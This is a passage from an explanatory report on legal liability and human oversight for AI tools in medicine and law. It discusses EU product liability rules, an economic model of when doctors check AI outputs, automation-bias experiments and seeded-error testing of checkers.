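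The patient has to prove that the insulin tool was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. One wrong dose in 200 may not make the tool defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a perfect tool, but an untested update that overdosed everyone with weak kidneys probably would. The developer is also responsible for defects that its own updates introduce after the sale.

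Several rules make it easier for the patient to prove his case. If he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology makes a defect or its causal link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, the patient may need to show only that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

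The presumption about safety requirements gives the AI Act some force in private claims. If the developer broke the accuracy rules in Article 15, the patient could use that breach to establish a defect. But those rules won't cover the insulin tool until August 2028 at the earliest, so for now the patient would have to rely on a breach of the device rules or another presumption.

The directive also treats the doctor's mistake very differently than American drug law does. A developer that sold a defective tool can't escape or reduce its liability to the patient by showing that a third party, such as a doctor who should have caught the error, also contributed to the harm. It may recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. Warnings still matter, because a court considers the instructions when it decides how much safety people could expect.

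The patient can win even if the developer took all reasonable care, which fills much of the gap that English law leaves. The main limit is a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

The directive helps less in the other two examples. It provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. A client who loses a lawsuit because of the AI-drafted brief has lost only money, so the directive does not cover him.

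The woman who takes lithium has suffered a physical injury, but she may struggle to show that a product caused it. The directive's recitals treat software as a product, but not information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours rather than minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that under the old directive the wrong health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

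A chatbot developer would cite that case. The woman could reply that the chatbot's software produced the false answer, while the newspaper only carried one. Her argument is better, because accuracy is part of how a chatbot functions, but no court has settled the point. If she won, the developer could not use its terms of service to exclude liability, though a court could reduce her damages if she was partly at fault.

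### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive mostly covers manufacturers, so a hospital is not liable under it for using a defective tool unless the hospital has substantially modified the tool. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that would have helped people sue for carelessness, including carelessness by firms that deploy AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

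Under that proposal, a court could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It could also have presumed a causal link if a hospital failed to use or monitor a system according to its instructions. The patient would still have had to prove the failure, and the hospital could have rebutted the presumption.

If the doctor never looked at the 20 units, the hospital can make the familiar argument that looking would have changed nothing. If the instructions required her to look, the withdrawn directive would have made the hospital produce evidence for that argument. Without the directive, the patient has to rely on national rules of proof, which vary. A breach of Article 26 may help him show that the hospital was careless, but the Act doesn't give him a claim for damages.

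### Compared with drug law

The learned intermediary doctrine and the AI Act both put a person between the product and the patient. The instructions required by Article 13 resemble a drug's package insert, and the overseer resembles the prescribing doctor. But a drug company that properly warns the doctor has usually met its duty to warn. Under the AI Act, an AI developer that has written good instructions still has to reduce risks through design, maintain accuracy and monitor the tool after sale.

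The Act also requires the hospital to choose someone competent and give her authority and support. The learned intermediary doctrine gives the hospital no such role, and generally assumes that a licensed doctor can use a warning. A firm that deployed a high-risk system the way the polio clinic in *Davis* gave out vaccine, with no doctor to weigh each patient's risk, would probably breach Article 26 before anyone was harmed.

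### Whether this produces checking or paperwork

The best argument for the Act's division is that it gives each task to the party able to do it. The developer can test the insulin tool on thousands of patients with weak kidneys, and the hospital can decide who oversees it and how many patients that person has. A regulator can demand test results without waiting for an injury. No doctor on the ward would notice the two extra units, but the developer has several chances to find the error because the Act requires it to test the tool, report its performance for particular groups and monitor it after sale.

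The objection is that a hospital can produce a document for nearly every duty. If a regulator visits after a patient's blood sugar has fallen, the hospital can show a letter appointing the doctor as overseer, a certificate from her training, a policy warning staff about automation bias and six months of logs. None of this shows whether she could have caught the missed meal or had time to try. Except for biometric identification, Article 12 doesn't expressly require the logs to record who reviewed an output, let alone how long the review took.

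McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the Act requires a human overseer but that nobody says exactly who this is or how to enforce the requirement. She overstates the enforcement problem, since regulators will be able to fine firms that assign nobody suitable. She also argues that AI systems penalise the person who overrides them, because the model determines what counts as a normal correction and can force the user to start over. That describes a chatbot better than a dose tool, but a hospital's managers could discourage refusals too. A doctor has legal authority under Article 26 to refuse a dose, but if her manager asks her to explain every refusal but never an acceptance, she will probably refuse less often.

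The Act is therefore likely to improve system tests more than output checks, though Article 9 could support a stronger duty. It requires testing to ensure that a system meets the other requirements, one of which is that people can oversee it effectively. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the developer has to measure how many wrong doses doctors catch when they use the tool under realistic conditions. The result would depend on each hospital's staffing, but the developer could test at several workloads and report the detection rate for each. The hospital would then know how much lower the rate would be if it assigned one doctor to forty patients.

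The Commission could adopt this reading without changing the law. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reproduces a Commission text, lists the guidelines the Commission plans for 2026, including sets on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of developers and deploying firms. Neither set appears to have come out by early December. Unless they address how to measure oversight, a training certificate will remain the easiest evidence for a hospital to produce.

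## Working out which allocation makes checking worthwhile

The EU AI Act sets duties in advance and backs them with fines. Economists usually start with who pays after an accident, because whoever pays has a reason to prevent the next one. They generally advise putting the cost on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

This party is easy to identify for some errors. It is the developer for the update that added two units of insulin for patients with weak kidneys, and the doctor, who can ask the nurse, for the missed meal.

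The advice gives no single answer when both parties can reduce the same error. Suppose the insulin tool occasionally makes up a dose. The developer can make this rarer, and the doctor can catch some of the remaining errors. If only one of them pays for the harm, the other has less reason to prevent it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) adds that a firm could in theory avoid all damage by verifying every output by hand, but would lose much of the benefit of using the system, so it also matters how much checking is worthwhile.

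### When an expert bothers to check

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this problem mathematically. An expert chooses between a safe action and a risky one. In the insulin example, the risky action is to give the full 20 units, and the safe one is to give less and measure the patient's blood sugar again. Before choosing, the expert can consult an AI tool and then spend resources on checking its output.

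The model has seven quantities. The values below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and do not describe a real ward.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | The expert's gain from the risky action | 10 |
| H | Harm to the patient if the risky action goes wrong | 90 |
| d | The expert's own loss if it goes wrong, from damage to her reputation and concern for the patient | 10 |
| q | Danger: the chance that the risky action would go wrong, before anyone consults the tool | 0.3 |
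| ρ | Reliability: the chance that the tool's output rests on sound information | Varies |
| k | The cost of checking one output | 1 |
| m | The chance that a check exposes an unreliable output | 0.8 |

A reliable output is always right and an unreliable one is right half the time by chance, so a tool with a reliability of 0.91 is right 95.5% of the time. Without the tool, the expert would choose the safe action, because the risky one gains 10 but carries an average loss of 30 (0.3 × 100).

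The model compares two main rules. Under operator liability, the expert pays for the patient's harm. Under developer liability, the developer pays if the expert followed a favourable output that was wrong. An expert who acts against the tool's advice pays under both rules.

Under operator liability, an unfavourable output only confirms the expert's caution, so she never checks one. After a favourable output she can play safe anyway, act at once, or check and act only if she finds nothing wrong. Checking beats acting at once if:

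m(1 − ρ)[q(H + d) − V] ≥ k[(1 − q)(1 + ρ) + q(1 − ρ)]

The left side is what checking saves per use and the right side is what it costs, both doubled to clear a fraction.

Over 1,000 uses at a reliability of 0.91, the tool gives an average of 682 favourable outputs, of which 13.5 are wrong. Checking costs 1 per output, or 682 in total, and catches 10.8 of the wrong ones. Each catch saves 90, because it avoids losses of 100 but gives up the gain of 10, so the catches save 972. The checks also expose 25.2 outputs that were right only by luck. The expert can't tell that these were right, so she takes the safe option and loses a gain of 10 on each, or 252 in total. The net saving of 720 is more than the 682 that checking costs, so she checks.

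She checks every favourable output when the tool's reliability is between about 0.28 and 0.91. Above that range, the burden of checking outweighs its benefit. Below it, the tool is so unreliable that she would do better to take the safe option without checking.

With these numbers, she never checks under developer liability. If a check showed that the output was unreliable, the danger would go back to 0.3. Giving the full dose would still be worth 7 to her (10 minus 0.3 × 10) as long as the developer paid for the harm, even though it would leave everyone together 20 worse off on average. A check would cost her 1 and could only give her a reason to pass up that 7.

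A stronger conscience doesn't reliably make the expert check when she should. Suppose d is 40 and H is 60, so that the total loss from a bad outcome is still 100. Under developer liability the expert now checks, but only at reliabilities between 0.10 and 0.30. Nearly all of that range lies below 0.28, where she ought to ignore the tool. At 0.80, where checking is well worthwhile, she still doesn't check. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that developer liability can lead to too much checking as well as too little.

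### How a better tool can do more harm

Under operator liability, the expert stops checking when the tool's reliability rises from 0.91 to 0.92. Harm then more than quadruples, from 2.7 to 12 patients per 1,000 uses, even though the tool has improved.

In the model, her decision to stop checking is still efficient after the fact, meaning that it is the best choice given how reliable the tool already is. She bears every cost and benefit under operator liability, so what is best for her is best overall. At a reliability of 0.92, checking would prevent 9.6 harms per 1,000 uses and save 864, but it would cost 908, made up of 684 in checks and 224 in lost gains. Overall value (gains minus harm, reputational losses and checking costs) rises from 5.51 per use at 0.91 to 5.64 at 0.92, compared with 5.60 if she had kept checking.

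Small changes in the assumed values would reverse this conclusion. If a check cost 0.93 instead of 1, or if the harm were 95 instead of 90, checking would still be worthwhile at 0.92. Per 1,000 uses, stopping saves 44, less than half the value assigned to one injury, and allows 9.6 more injuries.

The example also makes one injury worth only ninety checks. If a check takes a minute, that values an insulin overdose at an hour and a half of a doctor's time, which is far too low. With a harm of 9,000, the expert would keep checking until reliability passed 0.999. The model therefore shows that even doctors who pay for every injury will stop checking once a tool is reliable enough, and that this threshold depends heavily on what an injury costs them, but it doesn't show that they should stop checking good tools.

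### What the developer does under each rule

A serious weakness of operator liability is that, in the model, the developer spends nothing on accuracy. The expert can't see how much the developer has spent, so spending more doesn't raise the price she will pay, and the developer doesn't pay for harm either. The tool is therefore only as reliable as freely available research makes it. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out competition, which gives real developers some reason to improve.

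Under developer liability, each extra percentage point of reliability saves the developer 0.135 per use in damages if nobody checks. If experts check, it saves only 0.027, because they catch four-fifths of the unreliable outputs. Better checking can therefore lead to less reliable tools, because the developer has less incentive to improve them.

The law can encourage more checking or more investment in the tool, but not both. The table uses the same numbers to show how much the developer would have to improve the tool to make up for the lost checks.

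| Starting reliability | Harms per 1,000 uses, operator liability | Harms per 1,000 uses, developer liability, tool not improved | Reliability at which developer liability gives equal overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15 | 75 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 30 | 0.86 |
| 0.91 | 2.7 | 13.5 | 0.912 |
| 0.92 | 12 | 12 | 0.92 |

The last column leaves out the cost of improving the tool. A poor tool would have to improve by twenty points, while a tool that starts at 0.91 needs only a fifth of a point. This difference is the intuition behind the paper's main result, which is that operator liability can be the better rule only where it gets experts to check, and developer liability is always better once the starting reliability is high enough. The best rule may therefore change as tools improve.

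Liability allocations that produce equal value can still differ in safety. A tool that starts at 0.80 and improves to 0.86 under developer liability harms about 22 patients per 1,000 uses, compared with 6 under operator liability. The developer would have to raise the tool to 0.96 to reduce the harm to 6 without any checks.

Splitting liability between the expert and the developer is a compromise. If the expert pays for half the harm, she checks when reliability is between 0.15 and 0.75, and the developer's reward for each point of improvement falls by half.

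When the danger is low enough that the expert would take the risky action even without the tool (0.1 or less in this example), under either rule she acts on a favourable output without checking it. Developer liability is then clearly the better rule, because it doesn't reduce checking.

If buyers could see how reliable each tool was, however, operator liability would achieve both aims. Buyers would pay more for a better tool, so the developer would improve it, and experts would check whenever it was worthwhile. Trustworthy test figures could therefore partly replace developer liability. The AI Act's requirement to state accuracy in the instructions helps, provided that the developer measured it honestly and on patients like the hospital's.

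### Liability that depends on whether the expert checked

De Chiara and colleagues consider a third rule, conditional liability, under which the expert pays for harm if she didn't check the output and the developer pays if she did. With the numbers above, she now checks until reliability reaches about 0.94. At 0.92, her checking reduces the number of patients harmed per 1,000 uses from 12 to 2.4. In the model, this counts as excessive checking because it costs 44 more than it saves. Anyone who thinks preventing an injury is worth more than ninety checks will probably see the extra checking as an advantage.

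The rule requires the expert to prove that she checked and, in this example, what she found, but courts may not have the evidence to establish both. If the court can verify only that she checked, she has a reason to check and ignore the results, and she would do this until reliability reached about 0.95. At a reliability of 0.91, she would pay for 682 checks per 1,000 uses and still act on every favourable output. The tool would harm 13.5 patients, as many as if nobody had checked.

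A log showing only that a doctor opened the screen and clicked "reviewed" would encourage her to click without checking. A better system would require her to enter a fact that the check should establish, such as when the patient last ate, before she could accept the dose. A court could then compare her entry with the nurse's notes.

Conditional liability also stops working for very reliable tools. Once the expert stops checking, the developer no longer pays for harm and has no reason to improve the tool, so ordinary developer liability is better. For less reliable tools, conditional liability removes much of the case for operator liability. If courts can verify that a check took place, operator liability can beat both alternatives only when four conditions hold: checking is worthwhile, the tool's starting reliability is in the middle range, the expert's reputation matters little to her, and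 nobody can prove what the check found. The last two conditions may be common. The RISE Act, on its more likely reading, would protect the developer whether or not the professional checked, so it would give neither of them the incentives that conditional liability creates.

### Where the assumptions fail

**The analysis assumes that both parties can pay in full.** If the expert can pay only 50 of the 90, she stops checking once the tool's reliability reaches 0.79 instead of 0.91. If her insurer pays everything and charges the same premium whether or not she checks, she never checks, just as under developer liability. A start-up that can't pay likewise has little reason to improve its tool. De Chiara and colleagues cite an earlier model by Hay and Spier, in which it can help to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't.

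Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can also leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

**The expert pays for every harm** under operator liability in the model, but malpractice law usually doesn't hold a doctor liable if she checked carefully and missed the error. This rule gives her a reason to check, as conditional liability does, but the patient bears the loss unless he has a claim against somebody else. If the developer is also immune, nobody who could improve the tool has a financial reason to do so.

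**The model assumes that the expert knows how reliable the tool is.** If she believes its reliability is 0.92 but an update has reduced it to 0.85, she doesn't check. As a result, 22.5 patients per 1,000 uses come to harm, compared with 4.5 if she had checked. The model also assumes that she calculates correctly and acts on the result, and only studies of real checkers can test whether experts do this.

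**The model covers only one decision and one kind of error.** A doctor with forty patients has less attention left for the last dose than for the first, so checking takes more effort as the evening goes on. The model also assumes she is equally likely to catch every error, whether it is a missed meal or two extra units. With the numbers above, checking that catches fewer than 15% of unreliable outputs is not worthwhile at any level of reliability. For errors that hard to catch, such as the two extra units, operator liability would lead to no checking and no investment, and developer liability would be at least as good.

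### Rules that penalise checking

In the model, the only burden of checking is the expert's time. Some legal rules add to that burden. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms includes an example from defamation law, under which a person who publishes a false and damaging statement about somebody may have to pay damages. A person can be liable for what an AI system wrote only if they count as the publisher of that text.

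The taskforce's draft distinguished primary publishers, who create a statement, from secondary publishers, who pass it on. According to Mishcon de Reya, the final version asks whether someone "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Someone is more likely to meet that test if they manually review the AI output before publication, or if they deliberately use AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business.

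Suppose a volunteer-run website publishes 1,000 AI-written items, ten of them defamatory. If nobody reviews the items, a court might hold the group liable as the publisher of one of the ten. If a volunteer reviews them all and removes eight of the ten, a court might hold the group liable for both that remain. The review would then have doubled the number of items the group is liable for, and it would have reduced that number only by catching all ten. These numbers are invented, but they show how careful but imperfect review could increase a group's liability even as it removes most of the defamatory items.

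The problem is smaller for a newspaper, which publishes in the course of business and so probably counts as the publisher whether or not it checks. Awkwardly, though, the same statement encourages professionals to check. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that professionals could be negligent if they fail to validate AI outputs. A solicitor who reviews an AI-drafted press release for a client may therefore protect herself against a negligence claim while strengthening another claim against her.

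Not reviewing doesn't guarantee protection from liability either. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, the taskforce thinks that even a developer that only licensed its model could count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. They add that it is unclear how the statutory defences apply. The defence for website operators assumes that a "poster" wrote the statement, and an AI-generated statement may not have one. Parliament could remove the penalty for reviewing by providing that a reasonable review before publication never counts against the reviewer.

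Liability can also discourage a doctor from acting on what a check reveals. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, consider a tool that gives a diagnosis without reasons. A doctor who agrees with the tool owes nothing if it is right and perhaps only part of the damages if it is wrong, but a doctor who wrongly disagrees owes the full damages. If agreeing with a wrong output would cost her half the damages, she minimises her expected liability by agreeing with any tool that is right more than a third of the time.

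This calculation assumes that the doctor has no information of her own about whether the tool is right. If she knows that her patient has stopped eating, she has good reason to think 20 units is wrong, and the nurse's note would help her defend a lower dose. The pressure is greatest when she has only a vague doubt. Wei and colleagues want tools to explain their outputs so that she can find a specific reason for such a doubt.

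Pinsent Masons report the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously. This is sensible if the human input is real, but it may also tempt developers to keep a doctor clicking "accept" long after she has stopped catching errors.

### The case for making the developer pay

Several legal scholars favour developer liability for reasons that don't depend on this model. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes making manufacturers and deploying firms pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, even if nobody was careless. A federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation would pay fixed benefits and replace state injury claims. Logue's main reason is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent injuries most cheaply, among those who would respond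 to it. Consumers mostly wouldn't respond, partly because they misjudge risks and partly because their health insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products. Logue also thinks these injuries are insurable, so companies can reasonably include the cost of cover in their prices.

The woman who takes lithium fits this argument well. The insulin patient would also get compensation without proving whose mistake it was. But the scheme could charge both the hospital and the developer, so which of them should do more to prevent the next overdose would depend on how it divided the cost between them.

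Logue would not apply the scheme to legal and financial AI, so ordinary liability for negligent advice would still cover the AI-drafted brief. Logue's explanation concerns investments, where a market crash can hurt every client at once and no insurer can spread the loss. It applies less obviously to an invented citation, which usually harms one client at a time.

Where the injured person had no say in the use of AI, like a hospital patient, Herbosch would give them a claim against both the developer and the deploying firm. The developer would be strictly liable, while the firm's duty would grow with what it knew about the system and its limits. The developer would therefore have a reason to explain those limits well, because it could then pass on more of the responsibility to the firm. This works well for the missed meal, but the developer could not explain the fault behind the two extra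 units until it had found that fault itself.

Herbosch also points out that AI can have benefits its developer isn't paid for, such as better treatment for later patients. Full liability could then discourage useful systems, so Herbosch suggests that public subsidies or an insurance scheme might cover some of the loss.

Scholars disagree about whether liability makes developers more open. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees products liability as one of the most promising ways to reduce harm from AI. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, she expects it to force safety information into the open while regulators are still developing their rules. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, fears that developers will instead avoid investigating and disclosing new risks because the results could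 be used against them in court.

Both effects are plausible, and they probably apply to different information. A lawsuit can uncover test results that a developer already has, but it may discourage other developers from running similar tests. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main basis for suing developers, but would let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model had clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. A made-up insulin dose might count as such a failure, but a dose two units too high probably wouldn't. Ramakrishnan would also give government bodies or neutral experts the power to ensure that developers investigate risks properly, so that a developer could not protect itself by not running a test.

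## Testing whether the assigned person really checks

Economic models assume that experts will check an AI output competently if they have a good enough reason to. Researchers can test this by giving professionals incorrect advice and counting how many follow it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

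Doctors offered sound AI recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. The second average includes three cases in which the advice had no errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points in the cases where they occurred. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

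Giving sources with the advice helps on average, but it has a drawback. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each. The doctors recorded their own answer, saw an AI tool's answer with citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

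In 48 instances, a doctor had the right answer and the tool then offered a wrong one. Doctors kept their right answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the citations supported the tool, but only 8 times out of 23 when at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so some of the wrong answers that misled doctors may have been more plausible to begin with. But the doctors had looked at the sources and judged them, which many busy people don't do, and they were still misled most of the time when a source seemed to support the tool. A lawyer could be misled in the same way by a real case that only appears to support her brief.

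A third experiment shows why a comparison group matters. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in a randomly chosen subset. The doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one in 62.3% of consultations when the suggestions were hidden, and seeing them raised that share to 74.6%.

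When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion made the same mistake 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it still made that mistake 38.8% of the time, presumably because the cases were hard and the wrong answer was tempting. So when a doctor and a tool make the same error, that doesn't show that the tool caused the doctor's. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and one of the paper's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

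These results are milder than those of the best-known earlier experiment, a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

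### Reviewing text and code

People can be good at catching errors that are visible on the page. *For the record*, a review of tools that write clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It warns that omissions may be much harder to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The insulin dose that ignores a missed meal is this kind of error, since nothing on the screen looks wrong.

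Expert readers can also miss a flaw in the text in front of them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the engineers were submitting 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

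The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse did not rise, possibly because AI reviewers, which covered about 84% of changes by the end, caught defects that people no longer caught. He and colleagues also caution that many defects never lead to a reversal. They found that human checking declined, but not that the decline did any damage.

### Whether responsibility makes people check

Many participants in these experiments have no stake in getting the answer right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no such stake and earned more by finishing quickly. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to check explains much of the bias.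 Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors in Pakistan were also working on cases from their own field, although no real patient depended on them and nobody could sue.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick directly tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Volunteers performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. It therefore matters what people are accountable for, and a hospital that questions doctors about slow discharges but never about wrong doses is holding them accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

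*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who saw themselves as accountable verified more. But a hospital can't make a doctor feel accountable just by naming them in a policy, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

Evidence from company audits, outside the laboratory, conflicts. Since about 2009, the partner in charge of a British audit has had to sign the report in their own name as well as the firm's. Carcello and Li (2013) found that companies' accounts then showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings and that auditors more often qualified their reports by recording a reservation about the accounts. Audit fees also rose. In the United States, a 2017 rule required firms to name the partner in a form filed with the regulator.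 Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared companies affected by the rule with unaffected companies and found no clear improvement in audit quality.

The two rules differ, and signing a report may make a partner more careful than being named in a form. The British change also came during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. The American study's comparison groups make it the better guide to cause and effect, but it tested a weaker requirement and covered only the rule's early years. Neither study measured whether partners examined more evidence. A signature probably helps a little, and probably helps more if people who sign without checking face consequences, as lawyers now do.

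### How fear of liability changes behaviour

Responsibility can also make professionals avoid the tool, or avoid recording their opinion of it. For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American doctors about a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The doctors already have to click through safety warnings in patients' records, and those clicks become evidence that they accepted responsibility. They didn't know whether opening the AI's recommendation or its explanation would count in the same way, and said this uncertainty would make them avoid consulting the AI.

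The doctors had the same worry about reporting errors. One wanted to correct the tool's advice for patients with several illnesses, but feared how a court would interpret the box she had ticked if a patient later came to harm. Another would give the tool only the text already in his medical notes, because "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's." Most of the doctors also wanted errors corrected, because another doctor might act on the same bad advice. They were talking about an imaginary tool, though, and may behave differently with a real one.

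If doctors do hold back, the developer loses the reports that would reveal a fault such as the two extra units of insulin for patients with weak kidneys. A hospital could reduce the problem by telling doctors exactly what the tool records. Legislators could go further and keep error reports out of malpractice trials.

Doctors have some reason to fear disagreeing with an AI tool. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with about half if the system had missed it too. Jurors held the disagreement against the radiologist less when they were told how often the system raised false alarms.

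The experiment measured jurors' opinions, not radiologists' conduct, and it covered only cases in which the AI's alarm was correct. But a radiologist doesn't know in advance which alarms are correct. If rejecting a correct one carries such a high legal risk, she may accept doubtful ones too, and patients will have unnecessary scans. A hospital that knows its tool's false-alarm rate should keep a record of it, partly so that she can use it in her defence.

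### The overseer who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a human overseer can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the company that built or deployed the system.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was watching a television programme. Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was plainly at fault, but Uber had designed a job that required watching a machine that almost never requires intervention, which people do badly.

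In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Such a policy may be worse than none, because it reassures everyone and lets an agency use a system it would otherwise have had to justify. Green would make the agency show that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

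Defenders of human oversight can point to designs that improve it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested screens that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion, for example by asking for their own decision first or making them wait. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these screens than with ordinary explanations, although they disliked the most effective screens. Htin similarly suggests that a judge enter her reasoning before seeing a defendant's risk score. She would then have to reconcile the two if they differed.

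Even a simple warning may help. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned beforehand that the AI could be wrong later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. However, these are self-reports, which are weaker evidence than a record of the errors participants caught.

A design's reputation is not enough reason to trust it. The dermatology doctors also gave their own answers first, but they still often abandoned a correct one when a citation seemed to support the tool. Asking them to write down why they had changed their minds might have led them to keep some of those correct answers, but finding out would require a trial. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable, and a hospital or law firm can produce that evidence itself.

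### Counting the hours

The easiest test is to calculate how long the checks would take. Suppose the insulin tool makes 1,000 suggestions a week, and a proper check takes six minutes because the doctor has to read the record and ask the nurse about meals. Checking every suggestion would take 100 hours a week.

If the doctors have only 25 hours to spare, they can check 250 suggestions properly or give each of the 1,000 a minute and a half. If they pick the 250 at random, they can expect to catch at most a quarter of the errors, however skilled they are. The hospital can tell without an experiment that this arrangement fails. It can add staff, use the tool for fewer patients, or have software pick out the riskiest doses for the doctors to check, such as those for patients with no recent meal on record.

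The hospital should time people who check notes carefully, because a manager's guess at how long a check takes is likely to be low. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note. At that pace, 1,000 notes would take 75 hours.

### Planting known errors

Doctors who have enough time to check may still check poorly. In a seeded-error test, the hospital's pharmacy plants wrong doses among the real suggestions and counts how many the doctors catch. It might plant five among each week's 1,000 suggestions for ten weeks, for a total of 50. The doctors know that the pharmacy does this, but not when.

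If the doctors catch 20 of the 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 40%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54% (Wilson 95% interval). If the tool makes 20 real errors a week, about 12 get past the doctors, with a plausible range of 9 to 14. If they caught 40% of 200 planted errors instead, the interval for the detection rate would narrow to between 33% and 47%.

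A single detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose that 25 of the planted doses ignored a missed meal and the doctors caught 18 of them (72%), while the other 25 were two units too high for patients with weak kidneys and the doctors caught only two (8%). If 15 of the 20 real errors each week are of the second kind, about 15 errors get through, not the 12 that the overall rate suggests. The hospital should therefore plant errors like the ones its tool really makes and report each kind separately. It would then know which errors it can rely on the doctors to catch and which it has to raise with the developer.

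A law firm can do the same with briefs. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a test for AI citation checkers from real appeal briefs, and their method would suit human checkers too. They planted five kinds of error:

- cases that don't exist
- case names that don't match the citation
- wrong page numbers
- quotations with a word or two changed
- false accounts of what a court decided

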